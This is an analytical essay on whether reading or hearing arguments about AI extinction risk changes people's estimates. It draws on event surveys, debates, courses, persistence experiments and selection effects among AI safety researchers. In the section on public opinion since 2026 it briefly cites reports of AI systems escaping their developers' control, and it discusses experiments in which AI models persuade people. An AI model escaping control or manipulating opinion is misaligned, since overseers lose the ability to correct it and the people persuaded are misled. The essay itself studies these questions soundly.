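Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares compare this with polls that used the same statement, in which 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The polls are from different years, but the gap between the audience and the university's undergraduates suggests that the book's title attracted people who were already concerned. After the talk, agreement reached 96%. It could hardly have risen further, so this question is a poor measure of how persuasive the event was.

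The instruction to assume unimpeded development probably raised the estimates too. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% if nobody restrains AI companies and 10% if governments do, and that the two cases are equally likely. She should answer 60% to the question at Harvard, but 35% to a question about the overall risk. A talk could raise the first number and lower the second if it convinced her that AI is more dangerous than she had thought and that governments are more likely to restrain the companies.

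Kestin and Soares could not match another 64 respondents, because 40 answered only before the event and 24 only after it. Some people who disliked the talk may have left early or skipped the second survey. If the 40 who answered only beforehand had not changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Their estimates would have had to fall by an average of 14 points to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely because only 6 of the 89 matched people chose a lower range.

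The pressure to give a higher answer is harder to dismiss. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book it promoted and co-wrote the paper about its effects. Kestin, the paper's other author, conducted the interview. They acknowledged the study's limits and reported results unfavourable to the talk, but a comparison with people who hadn't heard it would have been more useful. For example, the organisers could have surveyed the audience of another Harvard book talk twice with the same questions.

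The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it also heard counterarguments. In AI Impacts' polls, estimates fell when each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Soares was at the Harvard event to answer objections, while poll respondents had only written texts, so counterarguments may lower estimates much less when an advocate can reply.

### Familiarity with the arguments

After the event, Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing. Judging by the totals, that person's estimate rose.

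| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Same range | Estimate fell | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who said they had known less beforehand raised their estimates more, which is consistent with the small changes among experts and forecasters who had already heard the case for AI risk.

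The fall among experts means very little, because it comes from two people, who probably each moved down one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the objections, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. That could be true of these two respondents, but they had labeled themselves experts.

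A more serious problem is that people chose their familiarity category after the talk. Those who had raised their estimates may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, and those who hadn't may have decided that they already knew the arguments. Either tendency would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were. Asking about familiarity in the first survey would easily have avoided this.

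Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between people's familiarity with the arguments and the risk estimates they gave before the talk. This also counts against the simple theory that more exposure leads to higher estimates. If hearing the case raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had already heard much of it should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. After the talk, the correlation was negative (−0.25), so people who knew the arguments better tended to give lower estimates.

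One possible explanation is that newcomers to the subject and people who knew it well came for different reasons. Someone who has barely heard of AI risk is unlikely to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless the idea already worries her, while people who know the subject well may come out of professional interest or to disagree. The newcomers who came would then have had much higher estimates than newcomers elsewhere, which could hide a real relationship between exposure and concern.

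Data from a different population gives some support for this. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* breaks down AI researchers' answers to a 2022 AI Impacts survey and finds that those who had thought more about human-level AI were more likely to put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher. But this correlation, like Field's, could also come from selection.

The sample may also have been too small. With 89 people, there is an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3. A sample this size would miss a correlation as weak as the one Field found between familiarity and concern (0.23 in size) about 40% of the time. The newcomers' 12-point rise may have been partly politeness, or earlier exposure may have raised the other attendees' estimates only temporarily. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it doesn't support the idea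 that people simply become more worried the more they read.

### The Munk Debate

The audience of the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 heard both sides argue at equal length over the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. All four are prominent AI researchers. Each gave a six-minute opening statement, and after short rebuttals they debated freely for about 40 minutes.

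Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. In the video of the debate, the result is 61% to 39%, but a commenter under Von Wendt's post reports a later tally of 64% to 36%.

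The later tally matches the organisers' own page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which gives a swing of 3 points and lists the skeptics as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports a 4-point gain for the skeptics. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but it would appear as 3 points if both percentages were rounded first, to 67% and 64%.

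Munk Debates (2023) relayed a news item from The Hub saying that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. This confuses the net change with the share of people who changed their minds. If 10% of the audience had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 7% had switched the other way, the net change would be 3 points even though 17% had changed their minds. The totals can't show whether the debate left nearly everyone unmoved or persuaded many people in opposite directions.

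The tallies can't show that the skeptics persuaded anyone on balance, either. Nobody knows how many people voted by email. If no one changed their mind, but 48% of the motion's supporters and 54% of its opponents replied, the final vote would be 64% to 36%, the same as the later tally. A gap that size is quite plausible, since people who think their side has won may well be more eager to vote.

Von Wendt, who describes himself as heavily biased toward taking the risk seriously, suspected that the skeptics had done even better than the vote suggests. A show of hands among the people visible behind the stage was nearly even. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI is possible but trusted people to build it safely, and von Wendt speculates that Mitchell's complete dismissal of the danger made LeCun seem moderate. He also thinks that familiar observations, such as that people have always feared new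 technology, were easier to follow than Bengio and Tegmark's arguments.

One commenter moved the other way. He thought the skeptics had the better arguments, but he already knew and agreed with everything they said, so the debate left him somewhat more sympathetic to Bengio. This is a sensible response, and it means that which way an audience moves may depend as much on which arguments are new to it as on which are better.

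A vote for or against is a crude measure of a risk estimate. Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 10% could support the motion both times, because most people would still call a 10% chance of human extinction an existential threat. Someone near the threshold for supporting the motion could switch sides after a change of one point. The debate therefore can't be compared directly with the Harvard talk, but the contrast is suggestive. Estimates rose after the talk, in which an advocate faced objections from a moderator, while support did not rise and may have fallen slightly after the debate, in which two advocates faced two determined opponents.

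### What courses have measured

A course lasting several weeks gives people far more exposure to the arguments than a talk does. However, no matched estimates of risk from students before and after a course appear to be public for the best-known AI safety courses or for university courses on existential risk. Their organisers have mostly measured other things.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, tracked participants' careers. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 participants in the 2022 course (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted. By early 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time (36%, though the post gives 37%). Some of these people would have entered the field without the course, and others may have needed contacts or technical knowledge more than persuasion, so the figures don't show whether their risk estimates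 changed.

In a survey of 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, another introductory course, most said they intended to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. The organisers of Alignment Jams, short events at which participants work on AI safety problems, collected more relevant data by surveying attitudes to AI safety before and after the first two events, according to a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. The commenter offers to share the anonymized results privately.

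Other courses had only a final survey, mostly about the teaching. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course on AI safety at a Japanese university. Of 35 students, 19 answered the final survey, and 16 of those said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims for reasoning about ethics and safety. The students who didn't answer may have been less positive, since people who enjoyed a course are usually more willing to fill in a voluntary survey about it.

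Harvard's CS 2881r, an AI safety course that the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, also collected feedback through an informal questionnaire, which 21 of its 69 students answered. A summary of the answers mentions that some students felt better informed but had not radically changed their overall views. This is the closest that any of these courses comes to a finding about beliefs.

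*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports a survey that asked students the same eight questions in the first and thirteenth weeks about how confident they felt in using AI for research. The study had no control group, and the paper describes its results as preliminary. None of the questions asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, although students could have answered that in less than a minute.

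Comparing people who have taken a course with people who haven't can't replace measuring the same people before and after. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class on AI expected AI to surpass people sooner, and were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention. The class may have changed their minds, but students who already expect AI to transform the world also have a reason to take one.

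### Why a rise during a course would be hard to interpret

Even good data from these courses would not isolate the effect of exposure to the arguments, because students also talk to each other. In Barak's course, students commented on the assigned reading online and discussed it with classmates before the lecture, according to *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. Tan and colleagues' students spent an hour of each session discussing a topic in fixed groups of five or six. If students' estimates rose over such a course, either the arguments or group polarization could be the cause.

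A course could easily reduce this problem by asking students for an estimate before each week's reading, another after the reading but before they see anyone else's comments, and a third after the discussion. The change between the first two estimates would mostly reflect that week's reading, and the change between the last two would mostly reflect the discussion. From the second week on, though, the previous week's discussion would also influence how each student reacted to the reading.

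Instructors may also influence students in ways that don't show in the reading list. Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, which he acknowledges as a potential conflict of interest, and says he has tried to invite speakers from elsewhere. Someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could assign the same papers and leave students with a very different impression of them.

Students also differ from other people before the first lesson. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated from the ML Safety Scholars programme, which the Center for AI Safety ran in summer 2022. About two-thirds of the programme's students had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% had some previous contact with AI safety or effective altruism. If their estimates had barely moved, it might have been because they had already heard the main arguments.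 Even a large rise would have been weak evidence about how people who would never apply would respond.

The people who leave a course can distort the results even more than the people who join it. Suppose 100 people start a course with an average risk estimate of 20%. The 40 least worried, who average 5%, lose interest and leave, and nobody changes their mind. The average among the remaining 60 is then 30%, because their estimates add up to 1,800 of the original 2,000 percentage points.

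An organiser who compared the averages at the start and end of the course would report a rise of 10 points, even though the course had caused none of it. In log-odds, the rise is 0.54, slightly more than the Existential Risk Observatory found in December 2022.

Matching each person's two answers, as Kestin and Soares did, removes this error. The 60 finishers averaged 30% both at the start and at the end, so the matched change is zero. Anonymous answers can be matched too, as in the Harvard polls. But matching does not make the finishers representative of everyone who started. If the course had raised each finisher's estimate by 10 points and had no effect on the 40 people who left, the matched change would be 10 points, but the average effect on everyone who started would be 6.

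To find the average effect, organisers would have to survey the people who left, even though they are the least likely to reply. They would also need a comparison group, which popular courses could create by lottery. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 course and made 342 offers. If it had chosen at random among the applicants near the borderline, it could have surveyed those who missed out to see how much interested people's estimates change without a course.

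## How long shifts last and whether repeated exposure adds up

The Existential Risk Observatory, AI Impacts, Field, and Kestin and Soares all measured change within a single session, so they could not find out whether people later returned to their old estimates. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, which describes the April 2023 study, acknowledges this limit and calls for studies that track people over time. Gates contacted AI researchers five to six months after interviewing them and asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect, but did not ask for a second estimate.

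In its summary of the December 2022 study, the Existential Risk Observatory says that, according to previous research, "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time". It doesn't name the research, but the figure matches findings by the political scientist Alexander Coppock. His experiments were about politics, not AI, and the figure is an average of very different results.

### What remains after ten days

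Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, analyzed 18 experiments on subjects such as capital punishment, free trade and the minimum wage. In each one, participants saw randomly assigned materials, gave their opinions straight away, and gave them again about ten days later without seeing the materials a second time. Coppock measured retention, the share of an initial shift that remains at a later date, by dividing the later difference between the groups by the first one. If readers of an article were 10 points more favourable to a policy than the control group at first, and 4 points ten days later, retention would be 40%.

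On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained. Rewording a question about gun control had a strong immediate effect that disappeared completely. When people saw research on whether capital punishment deters crime, 93% of the effect remained.

Coppock predicted that materials giving people a reason they had not considered would have more lasting effects than materials that only drew attention to something they already knew. Retention averaged 58% in the experiments where he predicted strong persistence, 34% where he predicted moderate persistence and 18% where he predicted weak persistence. He knew some of the results before making his predictions, but he had registered his predictions for ten of the experiments in advance.

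If Coppock is right, an article that introduces a newcomer to the idea that an AI system might resist being switched off should have a more lasting effect than headlines reminding her that AI could be dangerous. The increase in the share of the Observatory's participants who listed AI as an extinction threat may be especially short-lived if AI was simply fresh in their minds. The effects of appeals to authority may also fade quickly. Ten days after Coppock's participants learned what most economists thought about various policies, only 15% of the effect remained.

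Large initial effects did not last any better than small ones, so the 11-point rise after Yudkowsky's article is no reason to expect its influence to last better than that of the others. Materials that had no effect at first had none later either, which makes it less likely that Field's texts persuaded experts only after a few days' thought.

### Newspaper opinion pieces

One of the 18 experiments used material much like the Observatory's articles. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited about 3,570 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each person read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or, in the control group, nothing. The pieces took two to four minutes to read on average and moved opinions on their subjects by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The effect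 had shrunk to 52% of its initial size after 10 days and 50% after 30 days.

This is fairly strong evidence that people had really changed their minds. Each piece affected opinions on its own subject but had little effect on the other four, so readers weren't just becoming more agreeable. Some readers might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so Coppock and his co-authors gave half the participants another opinion piece as a distraction at the ten-day follow-up, but this made almost no difference. Only 69% of participants answered the final survey, but those who had read a piece were about as likely to drop out as those who had not.

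The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three authors and paid the participants. All five pieces argued for libertarian positions, and Cato scholars had written four of them. Cato published 944 opinion pieces in 2015, so it had an interest in a finding that such pieces work, just as the Observatory did. But it agreed in advance that the authors could publish whatever they found, and the authors preregistered most of their analyses. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects ten mistakes in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

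A second experiment tested four of the pieces on about 2,170 journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals. The pieces raised the share who agreed with the author by about 12 percentage points, compared with 20 points among the public.

Coppock and colleagues warn that their estimates may be an upper bound, because people who come across an opinion piece in a newspaper may skip it, read it less carefully or see an opposing piece beside it. The same is true of articles about AI risk.

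### Conversations with AI systems

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to persuade British adults in conversations about political issues, and measured how long the effects lasted. In one experiment, conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A 200-word message from the same model had a smaller immediate effect of about 7 points.

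*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models initially moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, only 14% of the effect remained, or a little under 2 points. A first version of the paper had appeared in June, so at least three months had probably passed. In a separate experiment, the models' effect on donations to Save the Children was undetectable after about four and a half months.

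The longer delay may be one reason so little remained. Another possible reason is that the models may have impressed people with a large number of facts, most of which they soon forgot. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. If that is what happened, a short article with one memorable argument could have a smaller immediate effect than a chatbot but a more lasting one.

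Some effects disappear within a week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of whether AI conversations and audio clips could change which party more than 3,800 Americans would hypothetically support. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips, both close to zero. The system card gives the initial effects only in comparison with human persuaders, so readers can't calculate how much of each effect lasted. Party loyalty is also unusually stable, and long-time party voters have a strong habit to return to.

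### Why AI risk may be different

Most people have no comparable habit when it comes to AI risk. This could make a shift last longer, because they have no settled opinion to return to and fewer friends or politicians arguing the other side. An older experiment that Coppock cites offers some support for this. It concerned the regulation of hog farms, which few participants had probably thought much about before. People who read a news story in favour of regulation were 24 points more supportive than people who read a story against it, and three weeks later the difference was 25 points.

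But an unfamiliar subject could also make a shift less durable. Rethink Priorities, in a 2023 poll on AI risk, worried that such questions might produce "pseudo-opinions" instead of real attitudes. Someone who made up an estimate of 10% before reading an article and 20% afterwards may make up another a month later, having forgotten both the article and her earlier answers. If so, follow-up surveys could find little retention because respondents never held much of a belief in the first place.

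Even if half is the right figure for AI risk, it applies to the difference between people who saw the material and people who did not. The Observatory had no control group, so it could not measure that difference. Suppose the articles and videos caused 4 points of its 6.8-point rise and a demand effect caused the rest. The demand effect would probably vanish as soon as the survey ended, and if half of the 4 points lasted, 2 points would remain instead of 3.4.

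### A model of repeated exposure

One article may have only a small lasting effect, but people interested in AI can read hundreds, and the effects might accumulate. In a simple model, each exposure adds an amount *s* to a person's log-odds, and a share *r* of the total shift survives until the next exposure. The total shift is *s* immediately after the first exposure, *s* + *rs* after the second, and *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* after the third. If *r* is less than 1, the total approaches a limit of *s*/(1−*r*).

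The table shows this limit for someone who starts at 5%. The two values of *s* are the average shifts in the Observatory's December 2022 study (0.49) and AI Impacts' main poll (0.07). The values of *r* are the 14% from the 2026 experiments on AI persuasion, the half from the opinion pieces, and a much higher figure of 90%.

| Share surviving until the next exposure (*r*) | Limit if *s* = 0.49 | Limit if *s* = 0.07 |
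|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8.5% (shift of 0.57) | 5.4% (shift of 0.08) |
| 0.5 | 12.3% (shift of 0.98) | 5.7% (shift of 0.14) |
| 0.9 | 88% (shift of 4.9) | 9.6% (shift of 0.7) |

With *s* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.5, the first article raises her estimate from 5% to 7.9%, the second brings it to 9.9%, and the third to 11.0%. After that, she forgets almost as much between articles as she gains from each one. If she kept reading articles indefinitely, her estimate would end up moving between 7.9% just before each article and 12.3% just after it.

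If *r* were 0.9 instead, seven articles would take her to 40%, and 21 would take her past 80%. That value could be realistic for a keen reader, because *r* depends on how much time passes between exposures. If effects halved every ten days, someone who read an article every day and a half would keep about 90% of her accumulated shift from one article to the next. But if each article added only 0.07, even with *r* at 0.9, no number of articles would take her beyond 9.6%.

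The model can therefore support almost any conclusion about repeated exposure, depending on the values of *s* and *r*, which nobody has measured well. Neither value of *s* comes from a comparison with an unexposed group, and the two values of *r* below 0.9 don't come from studies of AI risk.

### What the model leaves out

The opinion pieces lost about half their effect in ten days and then almost nothing over the next twenty, which doesn't fit the model's assumption that effects fade at a constant rate. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have remained after 30 days. Coppock suggests that a new argument seems especially important at first, and that people later give it less weight without forgetting it.

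If half of each article's effect were permanent, the total effect would grow without limit as someone read more articles. With *s* = 0.49, a person who started at 5% would reach 44% after ten articles and 90% after twenty. With *s* = 0.07, the same person would reach 7.2% and 9.9%. But Coppock and colleagues followed people for only a month, and the 14% retention in the 2026 experiments suggests that some effects keep fading after that.

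The assumption that every exposure adds the same amount is more doubtful, since the tenth article about AI risk will mostly repeat the first nine. If a reader forgot nothing but each article added half as much as the previous one, her total shift would still approach only 0.98, which gives the same 12.3% as before. The Harvard talk provides some evidence that the effect shrinks with repetition, since people who said they already knew the arguments well moved less than newcomers.

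New arguments could have the opposite effect. Someone might dismiss three articles because she can't see how software could harm anyone, then read a fourth that explains how and raise her estimate sharply. The model would not predict this because it treats the fourth article as a repeat of the first.

It also leaves out counterarguments. If she alternated between alarming articles and equally persuasive skeptical ones, with *s* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.5, her estimate would eventually swing between 3.7% and 6.8%. Even short counterarguments apparently reversed the direction of change in AI Impacts' polls, so people's estimates could depend more on which articles they choose to read than on how many.

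Even if readers retain half of an effect on average (*r* = 0.5), some may retain nearly all of it and others nearly none. With *s* = 0.49, the model's limit is 12.3% for a reader who retains half of the effect between articles, but 88% for one who retains 90%.

### Public opinion since 2023

News coverage of AI risk has grown since the release of ChatGPT, so repeated exposure should have had some effect on public opinion. If people retain about half of each effect and coverage is steady, concern should rise quickly and then level off. It should keep rising if coverage becomes more frequent, the arguments improve or the effects last longer than expected.

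Only polls that keep the same wording can test this. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to represent the population. It estimated that 9% thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from around the same time, whose question had no time limit, 17% called it very likely and another 27% somewhat likely. Treating these polls as a series would suggest that concern had halved almost immediately, from 44% to 22%.

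The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys are more useful here because they have repeated the same open question about possible causes of human extinction. The share of Americans who listed AI has risen in every round, most recently from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in 2026. This latest increase is probably not due to chance, since a 10-point difference between two samples of 300 is about 2.7 standard errors. It also took less than ten months, whereas the previous 9-point increase took twenty.

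Awareness has therefore not levelled off, which counts against the simplest version of the model, which assumes steady coverage and *r* = 0.5. But the surveys don't measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone could raise her estimate for AI from 1% to 10% and still leave it off her list because she was more worried about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. In Rethink Priorities' poll, only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

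AI itself has also changed. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that awareness rose in 2026 because of faster progress in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention that followed. A report that an AI system has escaped its developers' control is new evidence, so it could reasonably change the estimate of someone who had already heard every argument. A rising trend can't show how much of the change came from arguments and how much from events.

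Repeating the Observatory's percentage question without first showing people an article would test the model more directly. The average answer in December 2022 was 13.5%. If most people had since encountered the case for AI risk many times, and the average behaved like one person's estimate, the model with *r* = 0.5 would predict about 29% with the larger value of *s* and 15% with the smaller one. A survey of 300 people could easily distinguish these predictions, but it could not separate the effect of arguments from the effect of events either.

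A randomized experiment could test whether repeated exposure to AI risk arguments has a cumulative effect on people's estimates and how long that effect lasts. Researchers could send one group an article about AI risk every week for three months and another group articles on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups for their estimates during the reading period and again several months later. Both groups would be exposed to the same news about AI, so a lasting difference between them would have to come from the articles.

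## Whether exposure could explain the AI safety community's estimates

Reading about AI risk can explain the AI safety community's high estimates only if it can raise a typical outsider's estimate to a typical insider's. Both typical estimates are hard to determine.

### How large the gap is

For *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people working on long-term questions about AI at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

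Another team surveyed 75 people that year at an overlapping set of organisations. Respondents gave much lower estimates than those in Bensinger's survey, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Their estimates should have been higher, because the question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by people misusing it.

The largest samples of AI researchers in general come from AI Impacts. Newspapers quoted the median estimate of 5% from its 2023 survey, which is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median in the repeat survey was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

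| Group | Date | People | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers, Bensinger's survey | 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI systems do not do what was intended; no time limit | 30% | 40% |
| AI safety and governance researchers, other 2021 survey | 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse; no time limit | 10% | 23% |
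| "Concerned" experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 2023 | 11 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 | 25% | – |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts' third survey | 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts' fourth survey | December 2024 | 1,489 across three wordings | Same as above | 10% | 18% |
| Superforecasters who had read a report making the case for risk | 2022 | 21 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070 | 0.3% | – |
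| American public, AI Impacts' polls | 2024 | about 570 | Extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops very advanced AI; no time limit | 11% | 24% |

The public's median of 11% is more than twice the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The shift that exposure would have to explain is therefore smaller if people in AI safety resembled the public before they encountered the arguments than if they resembled AI researchers.

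Other polls of the public are hard to use here because they offered answers in words rather than probabilities, and someone who calls an outcome "somewhat likely" might mean 10% or 60%. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a later poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds warned of a moderate risk.

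The doubling of AI researchers' median from 5% to 10% overstates how much their answers changed. Their mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, with the three wordings combined. If two in every hundred had answered slightly lower, the median would have dropped below 10%, and it might have returned to 5% because people favour round numbers. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité*), which suggests a median a little under 10%.

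It is also unclear how well these samples represent the field. AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 email addresses and about 10% replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer her invitation to the previous survey. She told Scientific American that such surveys may favour junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard. The latest survey probably also included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its sample.

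The two 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers differ by even more, partly because Bensinger's survey included more of his colleagues at MIRI. Five of its 27 respondents who named an employer worked there, and those five gave a median of 70%. In the other survey, only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. But MIRI staff can't explain the whole difference, because Bensinger's respondents from other organisations still gave a median of 26%.

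The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Participants in the other survey picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, and Bensinger thinks this made low answers seem more normal. Young suspected the same of the buttons in AI Impacts' polls.

If 10% is the better figure for the AI safety community, its median was no higher than that of AI researchers in December 2024, and there is almost no difference for exposure to explain. The concerned experts' 25% is closer to Bensinger's 30%, although the Forecasting Research Institute recruited them because they were concerned. Bensinger's figure is the better test of exposure because it leaves a larger difference to explain.

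### How many articles it would take

Moving from an estimate of 5% to one of 30% is a shift of about 2.1 in log-odds, from about −2.94 to about −0.85. The Existential Risk Observatory's participants shifted by 0.49 after one article or video. If every exposure added that much and the effects didn't fade, four or five exposures would produce the full shift. AI Impacts' participants shifted by only 0.07 after a few sentences of argument, and at that rate it would take about thirty exposures.

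| Starting group | Median | Shift needed to reach 30% (log-odds) | Exposures at 0.49 each | Exposures at 0.07 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2024 | 11% | 1.24 | 2.5 | 18 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 1.35 | 2.8 | 19 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 2.10 | 4.3 | 30 |
| College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | 3.04 | 6.2 | 43 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.3% | 4.96 | 10 | 71 |

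With a target of 25%, every shift in the table would be 0.25 smaller. The choice of starting group matters much more, and the format of the question can too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its college graduates for odds, their median fell to 1 in 30 million. Someone who really held that estimate would need a shift of 16.4, or 33 exposures at the larger rate.

Taken at face value, these numbers support the exposure explanation, because anyone who works in AI safety has read far more than thirty arguments about AI risk, many of them longer and better than a news article.

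But the calculation favors the exposure explanation, because neither rate comes from a comparison with an unexposed group and people forget some of what they read. In the simple repeated-exposure model, if people retain half of the shift between articles, the total shift at the larger rate can't exceed 0.98, which is too small to account for any group in the table. To move from 10% to 30% at that rate, someone would have to retain about 64% of the shift between articles, and to move from 5% to 30%, about 77%. At the smaller rate, the figures are 95% and 97%.

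Many people have read the arguments and still give low estimates, including the superforecasters in the table and the skeptics in the institute's 2023 project. At Harvard, attendees who said they knew the arguments well arrived with estimates no higher than newcomers'. These results are a more basic difficulty for this explanation, because if exposure alone produced the community's estimates, people with similar exposure should give similar estimates.

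### A few strong responders

The calculation applies the average shift to everyone. Suppose instead that 1,000 people who all start at 10% read an article, and 50 of them jump to 40% while the other 950 don't move. The average rises from 10% to 11.5%. That 1.5-point rise is about the same as the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll, and a researcher might reasonably conclude from it that the article had hardly any effect.

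Suppose that some of those 50 take a course, apply for jobs and go to conferences, while the other 950 go back to what they were doing. The community that forms has an average estimate of 40%, the same as the mean in Bensinger's survey, even before its members talk to each other.

This result requires both exposure and selection. The 50 would still be at 10% if they hadn't read the article, and without selection the community would be a cross-section of the article's readers, with an average estimate of 11.5%. So exposure could be part of the explanation, but the example doesn't show that hearing the arguments would bring a typical person anywhere near 40%.

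This explanation doesn't require many readers either. If one reader in twenty responds this strongly, 20,000 readers would include 1,000 strong responders. Even if only one in ten of those joined the field, 200,000 readers would be enough to produce a field of 1,000 people. An article in a national newspaper could reach that many readers in a day.

Because this explanation fits small average effects so easily, it needs a separate test. One test would be to look for strong responders in AI Impacts' public polling data by counting the people who raised their estimates by 30 points or more after reading a real argument. Some would have done so only because they moved a slider carelessly or had no settled view. Counting equally large falls would not correct for this, since someone who starts at 10% cannot fall by 30 points. The right comparison is with people who read something irrelevant, but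 only about 45 people read the control argument about music. If 5% of readers respond strongly to a real argument, a group of 45 would contain about two of them, too few to distinguish from careless answers.

A second test is whether the increases in people's estimates last. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 40% during an online survey, but who forgets about it within days, will not change careers because of it.

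### Selection without persuasion

Selection alone might explain the AI safety community's estimates, without any effect from the articles. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 26% of researchers gave an answer of at least 25% (Portfolio). If an organization hired only from that group, all of its staff would have estimates of at least 25% without anyone having changed their mind.

Weaker selection would also be enough. Suppose a researcher's chance of joining the AI safety field is proportional to her estimate, so that someone at 40% is four times as likely to join as someone at 10%. The mean estimate among those who join is then the original mean plus the variance divided by the original mean. With the survey's mean of 18.3% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is 0.183 + 0.04/0.183, or about 40%.

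The exact match with Bensinger's mean is luck, because the standard deviation is a guess. A standard deviation of 15 points would give 31%, and one of 25 points would give 52%. But a fourfold difference in the chance of joining is plausible, because people who think there is a 40% chance that AI will end in disaster have a strong reason to work on the problem.

When the more worried AI researchers move into AI safety, they also lower the mean estimate of the group they leave. If 100 researchers have a mean estimate of 18%, and ten of them with a mean of 60% move into safety, the other 90 are left with a mean of about 13%. The two groups' means then differ by about 47 percentage points, although nobody has changed their estimate. Kestin and Soares similarly suggest that career choices may bias AI researchers' estimates downward, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone may choose not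 to help build it.

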